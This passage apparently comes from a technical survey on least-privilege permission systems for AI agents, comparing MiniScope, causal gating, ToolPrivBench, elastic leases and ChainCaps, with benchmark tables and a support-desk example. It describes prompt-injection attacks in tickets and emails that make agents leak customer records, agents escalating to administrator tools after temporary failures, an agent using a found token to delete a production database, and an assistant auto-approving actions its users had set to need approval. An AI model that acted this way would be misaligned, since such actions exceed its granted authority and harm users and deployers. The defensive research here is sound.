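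This isn't least privilege, because the two narrow scopes together authorise only five methods, all of which `desk.full` also authorises. Their combined cost is too high because the program double-counts reading a ticket and opening an attachment. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their cost function.

The order of requests can hide the error. If the agent first plans only the draft, it gets `replies.draft`. When it later needs to list tickets, `tickets.read` would add 3 to the total and `desk.full` would add 6, so it gets `tickets.read` and ends with five methods. The two requests give the agent less authority than it would get by planning both tasks at once.

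A deployer can correct the error by counting methods instead of scopes. The deployer gives each method *m* a variable *y*ₘ, requires *y*ₘ ≥ *x*ᵥ for every scope *v* that authorises it, and minimises the sum of all *y*ₘ. The sum is then 5 for the two narrow scopes and 6 for `desk.full`. MiniScope's design allows this change because it accepts other objective functions. The program would still return only one grant when a task has several minimal ones, as with some of Google's and Microsoft's permissions.

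### What MiniScope asks and enforces

An agent starts with no permissions. When its plan needs a new scope, the user sees the service's description of that scope and can refuse it, allow it once, allow it until the session ends, or always allow it, including in future sessions.

The agent never receives the user's real credentials. It gets a session token, and MiniScope intercepts every call, checks it against the token's permissions, and adds the real credentials only if the call is allowed. A compromised agent therefore can't submit a harmless plan and then carry out one that needs more authority.

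Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to answer an email about an event. The email also tells the agent to delete the message after replying and to add this step to its plan. When the agent revises its plan, MiniScope finds that the new plan needs full access to Gmail and asks the user for permission, which the user can refuse.

The defence works only when an attack needs a permission the user hasn't already granted. At the support desk, a user might approve reading tickets, reading records and sending replies to answer an ordinary question. A hidden instruction to send another customer's record uses the same three permissions, so MiniScope doesn't prompt the user. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the granted permissions.

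### MiniScope's evaluation

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten applications with 32 to 247 methods each, including Gmail, Slack, Notion and Zoom. A language model wrote the user requests. Some needed one method, some needed several in one application, and others combined three applications.

The MiniScope paper compared MiniScope's choices with those of five language models given the same plan and list of scopes. The commercial models chose a set as narrow as MiniScope's in 70–83% of cases, and the open models in 20–34%. For requests across several applications, the scopes GPT-5 chose authorised on average 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and those Qwen3-30B chose authorised 2.19 times as many.

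These comparisons use MiniScope's own cost function to measure over-privilege. A model that chose the two narrow scopes in the support desk's second plan would count as over-privileged, even though its grant is smaller. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often this affected the comparisons, but the average ratios suggest that the models usually chose broader grants.

MiniScope also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more than their advertised functions needed:

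| Connector | Methods authorised | Methods with MiniScope's scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors offered only reading, for example, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting emails and events.

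MiniScope's calculation added little time to requests across several applications, raising the average from 4.91 seconds without any checks to 5.23 seconds. Asking GPT-5 to choose the scopes instead raised it to 20.50 seconds and cost about six cents per request. These averages don't include the time the user takes to decide.

### Risk-aware causal gating

MiniScope lets the agent see every tool and blocks the calls it has no permission for. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide tools until the agent needs them. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, describes the current situation as a set of known facts and gives each tool a contract with these parts:

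- Preconditions are facts that must hold before the tool can run.
- Effects are facts that the tool adds.
- The risk level is low for reading, medium for reversible changes, and high for actions such as sending, deleting or paying.
- Authorisation variables are facts that must hold before the agent may see a medium-risk or high-risk tool.
- The cost is normally 1.

Before each step, the software looks for the path of tools from the known facts to the goal with the lowest score. A path's score is the sum of its tools' costs plus *λ* times the sum of their risks, where low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. A larger *λ* makes the software accept a longer path to avoid a risky tool.

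The software then shows only the authorised tools on that path that can run now. If there are none, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can supply a missing authorisation. If no trusted tool can do so, it shows no risky tool and asks for outside help.

This depends on where authorisations come from. Only a user's confirmation, a verification tool or a check by the system may add one. A tool that copies text from an email or web page is not allowed to, because an attacker could write the authorisation into the text.

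### Causal gating at the support desk

The support desk needs one extra tool for this method, `customer_verify`, which compares the address that sent the ticket with the company's list of accounts and ignores the ticket's text. These contracts are invented:

| Tool | Needs | Adds | Risk | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ticket_read` | Ticket number | Question | Low | None |
| `file_read` | Question | Record | Low | None |
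| `customer_verify` | Ticket number | Verified customer | Low | None |
| `reply_draft` | Question, record | Answer | Medium | Verified customer |
| `reply_send` | Question, record | Answer | High | Verified customer |
| `web_fetch` | Web address | Page text | Low | None |

Every tool costs 1 except `reply_draft`, which costs 2 because a human has to check the draft. The path through `reply_send` scores 3 + 4*λ*, and the path through `reply_draft` scores 4 + *λ*. With *λ* = 0, the software prefers `reply_send`. It switches to `reply_draft` when *λ* exceeds 1/3. With Iyer and Babu's default of *λ* = 2, the scores are 11 and 6, and the agent sees these tools:

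| Step | Newly known fact | Next tool on the path | Tool shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket number | `ticket_read` | `ticket_read` |
| 2 | Question | `file_read` | `file_read` |
| 3 | Record | `reply_draft` | `customer_verify` |
| 4 | Verified customer | `reply_draft` | `reply_draft` |
| 5 | Answer | None | None |

At step 3, the software hides `reply_draft` because nobody has verified the customer yet. It never shows `web_fetch` because no path to the goal needs it, which blocks the attack that uses `file_read` and `web_fetch`.

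The other attack path can still work. If the desk has no `reply_draft`, the agent sees `reply_send` at step 4. An attacker who is a real customer could submit a ticket with a hidden instruction. At step 2, the agent obeys the instruction and uses `file_read` on another customer's record. `customer_verify` then correctly verifies the attacker, and `reply_send` sends the attacker the other customer's record.

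The agent has at most one tool at a time, and each tool is safe alone. The leak is possible because the ticket and the record stay in the agent's context, as they would after a deployer withdrew a tool. In the version with `reply_draft`, the human reviewer protects the record, and the gating helps only by steering the agent towards that tool.

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk levels don't capture tools that are harmless alone but dangerous when used in sequence. They also exclude attacks that change a visible tool's inputs, such as which record `file_read` opens.

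### Testing causal gating

Iyer and Babu built a benchmark with 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before the agent has authorisation for it. They added three versions of a hidden instruction to each of these 80 tasks, for 240 attacks. The agent was a simple program that always obeyed a hidden instruction if it could see the tool the attacker wanted.

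| Method | Medium-risk and high-risk tools visible per step | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten tools that best match the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| All tools that can run now | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next tools on the shortest path | 0.20 | 25% |
| Causal gating, *λ* = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task with each of these methods. The authorisation check blocked all attacks at every tested value of *λ*, so the risk penalty wasn't responsible for stopping them. The penalty did affect whether the agent could finish its tasks. With *λ* = 0.5, the software kept choosing a short path through a tool it had to hide, and success fell to 89%.

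Iyer and Babu then replaced the program with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. All seven made the attacker's call in 25% of attacks when they saw the next tools on the shortest path, and in none with causal gating. The 25% comes from the 20 of 80 tasks that Iyer and Babu built with a dangerous shortcut. They also forced the models to select a tool where the service allowed it, so a model that saw only the dangerous tool could not refuse. The experiment shows that the software hid the tools correctly, but reveals little about how the models respond to attacks.

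The 0% figure looks stronger than it is for two reasons. First, Iyer and Babu's argument for it considers only the step at which the hidden instruction arrives, but in 20 of the tasks the agent is supposed to send an email at the end, and the instruction is still in its context when `send_email` appears. Second, some authorisations are easy to get. In the benchmark, reading an email supplies the approval for deleting it, so requiring that approval provides little protection if a task's path ever includes deletion.

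When Iyer and Babu let the hidden instructions forge authorisations, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same rate as without the check. They wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves and haven't yet tested the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

The method also relies on accurate contracts. AgenTRIM, another 2026 system, addresses this by checking the agent's tool interfaces before the agent runs, then filtering the tools at each step. The check helps because a filter misses any effect that a tool's contract omits, such as the image loading that could let `reply_draft` send data out.

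### Which combinations each method can miss

The methods grant permissions at different moments and with different information:

| Method | What it knows when it grants | Combinations it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MCP step-up | The call that failed and the scopes already requested from that server | Permissions on different servers |
| MiniScope | The calls in the plan and the permissions already granted | Permissions for different services, and new uses of old permissions |
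| Causal gating | The goal, the current facts and the tools' contracts | Tools that the agent uses at different steps |

MiniScope has the most information about what the agent will do next, but its plan can only reflect what the agent knows at the time. For example, an agent can't tell whether a ticket requires a customer record until it reads the ticket. It then revises the plan, and an attacker's text in the ticket may influence the revision. Causal gating avoids this problem because the deployer writes the goal and the contracts in advance, but someone has to describe every task as a set of facts.

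MiniScope could cover dangerous combinations with a small addition to its program, a limit on how many members of each minimal unsafe set the agent may have. It would then have to solve for all services together, because one service may supply private data and another a way to send it out. Zhu and colleagues solve for each service separately, which works for costs because the cost of Gmail's scopes doesn't depend on Slack's.

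Causal gating would require the software to compute the closure of the next tool together with everything the agent has already read. Surapani and colleagues recommend a similar check at every tool call, which would consider both who delegated the authority for the call and where the content that prompted it came from. At the support desk, the software could then refuse a `file_read` request for another customer's record because the text of a ticket prompted it.

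### The burden of repeated approval

MCP and MiniScope both leave the final decision to a person. To estimate how often MiniScope would interrupt, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent. MiniScope prompted the user on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. When a language model played the user, MiniScope showed a quarter as many prompts as a system that required separate approval for each method. No real people took part, so the simulation doesn't show whether users would read the prompts or make good decisions.

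In the simulation, a user who always chose "Always allow" saw only a few prompts at the start. Granting permanent access is therefore the quickest way to stop the interruptions, so users have an incentive to do it, even though it gradually replaces least privilege with full access.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which the researchers tried in May and June 2026. Four of the five agents relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission setting and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

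Some permission settings gave users less control than they appeared to. When Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling them. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a similar automatic review, but it was off by default and users could switch it on or off for a whole session.

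Withdrawing approval was also difficult. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, did not let users revoke access to a folder within a session, and old sessions kept their access when reopened. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and MiniScope allows this only between sessions.

Michael and Roesner warn that frequent permission prompts can make users ignore warnings and grant too much access. They base this on earlier research into privacy fatigue and didn't measure the effect themselves. Twelve of the proposed systems try to reduce the user's effort, mostly by accepting rules in ordinary language or by predicting what the user would allow. A prediction can be wrong, and a language model that writes or enforces the rules may itself be vulnerable to prompt injection.

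An approval can also outlast the situation it was meant for. The software company WorkOS gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the call goes ahead. MCP's step-up procedure deals with missing scopes but gives the server no standard way to check whether a person still agrees.

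Remembered approvals can even give the wrong program access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an MCP server that connects many applications to another service under a single identity. After a user approves that identity once, the service remembers the approval in the user's browser. An attacker can then register an application with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the service skips its consent screen, and the attacker's application gains access to the user's account. Like Hardy's compiler, the MCP server is a confused deputy. The guidance requires the server to ask for consent separately for each application and to show which scopes that application requests.

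Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide well, because a prompt about sending replies doesn't show that the agent can already read outsiders' tickets and private records. A deployer could compute the closure before each request, grant safe additions automatically within preset limits, and ask the user only when an addition would open an attack path. If the agent requested `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_send` in that order, the user would see one prompt, for `reply_send`, instead of three. The deployer could use that prompt to explain that a ticket might now cause the agent to send a customer's record to an outsider, and to offer `reply_draft` instead.

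## Agents that reach for more privilege than they need

The agent usually triggers the request for more permissions, either by making a call that fails, as in MCP's step-up procedure, or by writing the plan, as in MiniScope. If the agent tends to prefer powerful tools, it will accumulate permissions faster than its tasks require. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models seldom start with an unnecessarily powerful tool, but that many turn to one after a weaker tool fails.

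### How ToolPrivBench measures over-privilege

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task, three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any one of the six can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient, because using a high-privilege tool would be reasonable if the low-privilege ones couldn't complete the task.

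In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The low-privilege tools enrol the student through an adviser, the registrar or the course software. The high-privilege tools force the entry as an administrator, write directly to the database or edit a file on the server.

An agent's choice of tool is over-privileged if a lower-privilege tool is sufficient for the task and the agent hasn't yet ruled it out. In practice, Yang and colleagues count a low-privilege tool as an available alternative until the agent has tried it once.

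The agent has five turns. Each low-privilege tool fails on the first call with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and works on the second. High-privilege tools work immediately. The over-privilege rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models had an over-privilege rate above 30%. Qwen3-8B had the highest at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to use administrator powers or bypass a safety check than to act on more users or systems than necessary. Newer models also have this problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that *FORTIS* found substantial over-privilege in ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and more errors when the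 user's request was incomplete.

The agents in ToolPrivBench already had all six tools, so they broke no rule by using the powerful ones. A deployer could have prevented that use by withholding those tools. The benchmark therefore measures how agents choose among tools they have, which is only indirect evidence about the permissions they would request.

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models a task and a terminal environment and had them write a policy stating which files the agent could read, change or run. Tu and Tu report that frontier models omitted access the task needed and included access it didn't need. Even a policy without either mistake may be one of several minimal grants, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* finds no standard rule for choosing among them.

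### Escalation after a failure

In the enrolment scenario, Qwen3-4B first called the adviser's tool. The call returned an error message that the service was temporarily unreachable, with an instruction to retry. The agent then forced the entry as an administrator, without retrying or trying either of the other two low-privilege tools.

GPT-5.2 did this less often, but its behaviour also changed as failures accumulated. It used a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures reduce a model's confidence in the low-privilege tools. But every run included failures, so establishing the cause required a comparison with runs that had none.

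In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) compared how often three small models chose over-privileged tools with and without temporary tool failures. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 6.1%. With temporary failures, these rates rose to 56.6% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B had the same rate in both conditions, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The researchers didn't run the comparison on larger models.

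An agent can escalate its privileges without anyone granting it a permission, as happened at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task. It searched for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also authorised deleting stored data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's production database and its backups.

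The founder later said that the data had been recovered. This is his account of one incident, and the agent's written explanation afterwards is poor evidence of why it acted. But the incident shows that an agent's actual permissions include those of every credential it can find and use, whether or not the deployer recorded granting them.

### Instructions and training

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from reaching for more privilege than they need. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privilege rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's over-privilege rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The tasks in ToolPrivBench are legitimate, so learning to refuse harmful requests teaches an agent little about which tool to use.

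A direct instruction to follow least privilege helped more. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, it reduced the over-privilege rate from 56.6% to 29.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 38.4% to 9.9% for Qwen3.5-397B. The instruction also included advice to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same privilege level, before escalating. Every low-privilege tool in the benchmark works on the second call, so this advice gives the agent the solution. The experiment doesn't show how much a general instruction to use little privilege would help without the retry advice.

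Yang and colleagues also trained three small models to use less privilege. The models first learned from 1,994 examples of careful tool use. They then practised in a simulator that gave these basic rewards:

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with only low-privilege tools | 1 |
| Tried all three low-privilege tools, but didn't complete the task with them alone | 0.3 |
| Used a high-privilege tool before trying all three | −1 |
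| Anything else | 0.1 |

Training reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privilege rate from 64.9% to 27.02%. The trained Qwen3-4B had a rate of 39.71%, and a variant that reasons before it acts had a rate of 18.93%. All three models kept at least 95.8% of their original scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection.

In the simulator, as in the benchmark, each low-privilege tool failed once and then worked, so the models may have learned to expect this pattern. But real services can fail for longer. The reward of 0.3 also makes escalation acceptable once every low-privilege tool has failed once, even though a retry would have worked.

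Tu and Tu's results suggest that training an agent to use less authority transfers poorly to new situations. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 terminal and MCP tasks and penalised it for using more authority than each task required. On 500 new tasks of their own, the share it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, but its over-privilege rate on ToolPrivBench barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. The 98.48% came from the best of three training runs. The other two reached about 86% on a smaller test, where the best reached 97.63%.

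The researchers then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on the failures in ToolPrivBench. The trained agent used an unnecessarily powerful tool less often, in 38.05% of scenarios, and adding an instruction reduced the rate to 26.65%.

### Showing agents the privilege of each tool

A model might also choose badly because a tool's description doesn't make its privilege clear. Parkinson and colleagues tested this by running eight models on all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios under five conditions:

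- Baseline: the original tool descriptions and no instruction about privilege.
- Labels: each description ends with a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, such as "administer, cost 9/10".
- Instruction: the agent receives the least-privilege instruction.
- Both: the agent receives the labels and the instruction.
- Control: each description ends with a typical response time, in the same format as the labels but irrelevant to privilege.

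They measured how often an agent used a high-privilege tool as its first choice, before trying all three low-privilege tools, and at any time. The middle measure is ToolPrivBench's over-privilege rate:

| Model | Baseline | Control | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 62.3% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 64.7% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
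| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 21.7% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 42.5% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The privilege labels significantly reduced the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost no room to improve. Adding response times did not significantly reduce the rate for any model and significantly raised it for two, so the labels worked because of their information about privilege, not because they added text.

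But the over-privilege rate makes the labels look more effective than they were. It excludes an agent that tries all three low-privilege tools once and then uses a powerful one, although retrying any of the three would have worked. The other measures for Qwen3.5-397B show the difference:

| Condition | First choice | Before trying all three | At any time | Completed without a high-privilege tool |
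|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Control | 4.8% | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Labels | 2.2% | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 0.9% | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 0.4% | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed escalation rather than preventing it. For DeepSeek-v3.2, they even increased the rate of using high-privilege tools at any point from 62.9% to 71.3%. Combining labels with the instruction increased safe completion for seven of the eight models, but the instruction alone did better than the combination for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

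The same gap appears in the original benchmark results. Kimi K2.5 had a baseline over-privilege rate of only 18.0%, but it used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. A model can also have a low rate while leaving tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the baseline scenarios, usually because it tried each low-privilege tool once and then reported the failure. A deployer would probably prefer this to an unnecessary administrator override, but a retry would have completed the task.

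The cost labels in this experiment were unusually good. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted them without knowing which tools the benchmark classed as high-privilege, yet they perfectly separated those tools from the rest in every scenario. In a smaller test with two models, most of the benefit remained after 30% of the costs were replaced with random numbers. A model may also follow a wrong label, so an attacker who can edit a tool's description could give a dangerous tool a low cost. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an addition to enforcement outside the model, such as MiniScope's check on every call.

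### Elastic least privilege

A harmless permission can become dangerous because of what the agent already holds, and a fixed label can't show this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes pricing each permission according to which others the agent holds. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within an "envelope" set by its owner. A separate program, the issuer, charges for each borrowed permission by the minute and withdraws it when the lease expires. A "ceiling" lists combinations that the agent may never have, including Meta's three properties together.

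Prices depend on three factors:

- Power, *w*, is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- Proximity to the ceiling sets a multiplier, *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination's properties that the session already has.
- A repetition factor, *h*, starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

The total price per minute is *s* × Σ *hw*, summed over the borrowed permissions. The agent pays from a budget that refills over time, and it loses everything it has borrowed if the budget reaches zero. It sees the price of each option in advance and can return a permission early to stop paying for it.

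At the support desk, `ticket_read` could be part of the baseline, so each session starts with property [A]. Borrowing `file_read` adds [B], which makes *φ* = 2/3 and *s* = 3, so the first request uses 3 units of the budget per minute. `reply_send` would add [C], and the issuer refuses it regardless of the budget. The issuer still refuses it after `file_read` expires, because a session keeps its properties until the software discards the agent's context.

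In the proposal's main example, a coding agent reads a repository to diagnose a fault and borrows write access only when it is ready to fix it. The total is 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes. In a second example, a hidden instruction makes the agent borrow access to eight private repositories, but the ceiling prevents it from publishing their contents. The numbers come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, so they aren't evidence of how a real agent would behave.

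The system is still a design. The label experiment tested only whether agents respond to visible costs, which were fixed and unenforced. The researchers have not yet tested whether agents respond to changing prices, return permissions early, or complete ordinary tasks within an enforced budget.

The ceiling's guarantee also holds only if the property labels are correct and the issuer controls every credential the agent can reach. The guarantee would not have covered the token in the PocketOS incident. The budget limits how much power the agent borrows and for how long, but it may not limit the harm, since a private record can leak in seconds.

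### Responding to a timeout

These results matter for any rule that adds permissions when an agent gets stuck. A timeout is not evidence that the agent lacks authority. If the deployer responds to each one by granting a more powerful tool, the agent's permissions will come to depend on which services have been unreliable rather than on what its tasks require. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, security guidance from Amazon Web Services, lists a similar common mistake, widening access after access errors without investigating them, which leads to "reactive grants that are never revoked".

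Suppose the support desk's agent holds `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_draft`, and the drafting service fails for three minutes. The agent could wait five minutes and retry, or the deployer could grant `reply_send`. The grant might last 15 minutes, the shortest credential lifetime AWS recommends, or it might have no expiry date and remain until the next quarterly review, 90 days later. Assume that a ticket arrives every five minutes, day and night, and that one in a thousand contains a hidden instruction that would work:

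| Response | Tickets handled with an open attack path | Expected number of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 0 | 0 |
| `reply_send` for 15 minutes | 3 | 0.003 |
| `reply_send` for 90 days | 25,920 | About 26 |

All three responses get the customer an answer. The temporary grant saves a few minutes and carries a small risk, but a record the agent has already sent can't be recalled when the grant expires. The permanent grant is far more dangerous because the attack path stays open. It also raises success from 0.85 to 0.90, so a reviewer who looks only at ticket statistics would have a reason to keep it.

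An attacker may also be able to cause the fault. If a ticket with a huge attachment makes the drafting service time out, a rule that grants `reply_send` after a timeout lets an outsider decide when the agent gets the permission the attack needs.

Retrying is also risky because a call can succeed without its confirmation arriving. A second call to `reply_draft` might create a duplicate draft, which the reviewer can delete, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice. The agent should check whether a refund or similar action went through before retrying it. If the service stays down, the agent can leave the ticket in a queue or pass it to a person.

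An error such as `insufficient_scope` may mean that the agent lacks a permission its task needs. AWS recommends investigating whether the access is legitimate and withdrawing elevated permissions automatically when the operation or session ends. Even a temporary permission can complete an attack path, so before granting it the deployer should check what the agent could do by combining it with its existing permissions.

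## Limiting attack paths among tools and agents already in use

Some tasks need tools that are dangerous together, so an agent can't do the task if the deployer withholds one of them. For example, an agent that sets up a software project and publishes it needs one tool to handle files and another to upload them. The deployer can instead grant both tools and restrict what they may do with particular data. The same problem arises when the tools are split among several agents.

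### A leak without an attacker

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key for a cloud service, so the agent copies the key with one tool and uploads it with another. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

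Both requests came from the user, and the agent read nothing written by an outsider, so a filter for hidden instructions would have found nothing. The agent had private data and a way to send data out, a combination that Meta's Rule of Two allows. A ban on publishing would prevent the leak, but it would also block the many configuration files that contain no secrets. Whether to allow publishing depends on what is in the file, which nobody knows until the agent runs.

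Adam and colleagues propose a separate policy for each tool call. Their system works in three steps:

1. A program analyses the tool's code and lists every effect the tool could have, such as writing a file or contacting a network.
2. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox, which checks the effect against a policy just before it happens. The analysis confirms that no effect lacks a sandbox and that the tool can't alter the policy.
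3. When the agent calls the tool, software on the user's side compares the list of effects with the user's policy. If it allows the call, it sends the sandboxes a policy for that call only.

For the publishing call, the policy can block the network, or it can hide the configuration file and still let the agent publish the rest of the project. Hiding the file works only if the agent hasn't yet committed it to the project's history, because Git uploads the history even when the original file is hidden.

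The code analysis is necessary because a tool's description may be incomplete. In one example, a tool described as only writing files also sends usage statistics to an outside server.

The researchers tested three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version, by replaying recorded sessions:

| Protection | Harmful versions blocked | Harmless versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
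| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The experiment covered six cases and assumed that every call already had the right policy, including the knowledge that the configuration file held a key. It shows that the sandboxes can enforce a good policy, but not that a deployer can produce one, which is the hardest part. The prototype also covers only tools written in Rust. Many tools are in Python or JavaScript, where the analysis would be harder and would probably reject more legitimate calls.

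### Narrowing what data may be used for

The policy can also travel with the data. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a mailing list. The agent has permission for every call, yet salary data leaves the company, which the paper calls "permission laundering".

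ChainCaps is a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers. It gives every piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations the data may still reach. The deployer sets the budget for each original source. When a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the output's budget is

*B(y)* = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is the largest budget the deployer allows for anything the tool produces. If salaries may go only to the user's screen, and the industry figures may go to the screen or into an email, a summary of both may go only to the screen, so ChainCaps blocks the email.

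Nobody can tell which parts of a language model's context influenced a particular output, so ChainCaps keeps one budget for the whole context. It narrows that budget each time the agent reads something and applies it to whatever the agent does next.

By the non-amplification theorem, ChainCaps lets data reach a destination without a special exception only if every original source that contributed to the data had that destination in its budget from the start. This holds because each step takes the intersection of its inputs' budgets, so no step can add a destination that one of its inputs lacked. Summarising, translating or merging data therefore can't restore a permission that the data has lost. The exceptions are signed tokens that each permit one particular request and work only once.

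The theorem doesn't show that the original budgets were sensible. It also assumes that all the relevant data passes through ChainCaps. In the GitHub case, a shell command could copy the configuration file without returning its contents to the agent. The command would pass through ChainCaps, but the key in the file would not. *ActPlane* (2026) works at a lower level, labelling files, processes and network connections in the operating system. A label on the configuration file would pass to any process that read it, and from there to the copy.

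Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, with three runs of each:

| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
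| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The remaining failures were mostly cases where data moved through scripts or shell commands, outside ChainCaps' reach.

These results depend on expert descriptions of each tool's sources and destinations. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when it had such descriptions and 90.9% when the descriptions were written from a checklist. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3%, and half of the harmless tasks failed. The two lower percentages match 10 and 3 out of 11, so the test may have included as few as 11 attacks. Even so, the large drop suggests that a careless deployer would get little protection.

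The researchers also replayed the recorded runs through simplified versions of two rival approaches. On GPT-5.1's runs, ChainCaps blocked 59.5%, compared with 16.1% for FIDES, an earlier system that labels data by secrecy and trust, and 10.1% for a method that isolates each tool. All the replay percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 168, the number of attack runs per model, so they probably include runs in which the model never attempted the attack. That would explain why even ChainCaps' figure is so low.

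### A budget for the support desk

The support desk's best unsafe set, `ticket_read`, `file_read` and `reply_send`, resolves 90% of tickets. A rule of this kind could let the deployer use it. Suppose each customer's tickets and records may go only to that customer or into a draft for the human reviewer. Customer 17 submits a ticket, and the agent then reads either customer 17's record or, because of a hidden instruction, customer 42's:

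| What the agent reads | Budget of the new data | Budget of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket from customer 17 | Customer 17, reviewer | Customer 17, reviewer |
| Then the record of customer 17 | Customer 17, reviewer | Customer 17, reviewer |
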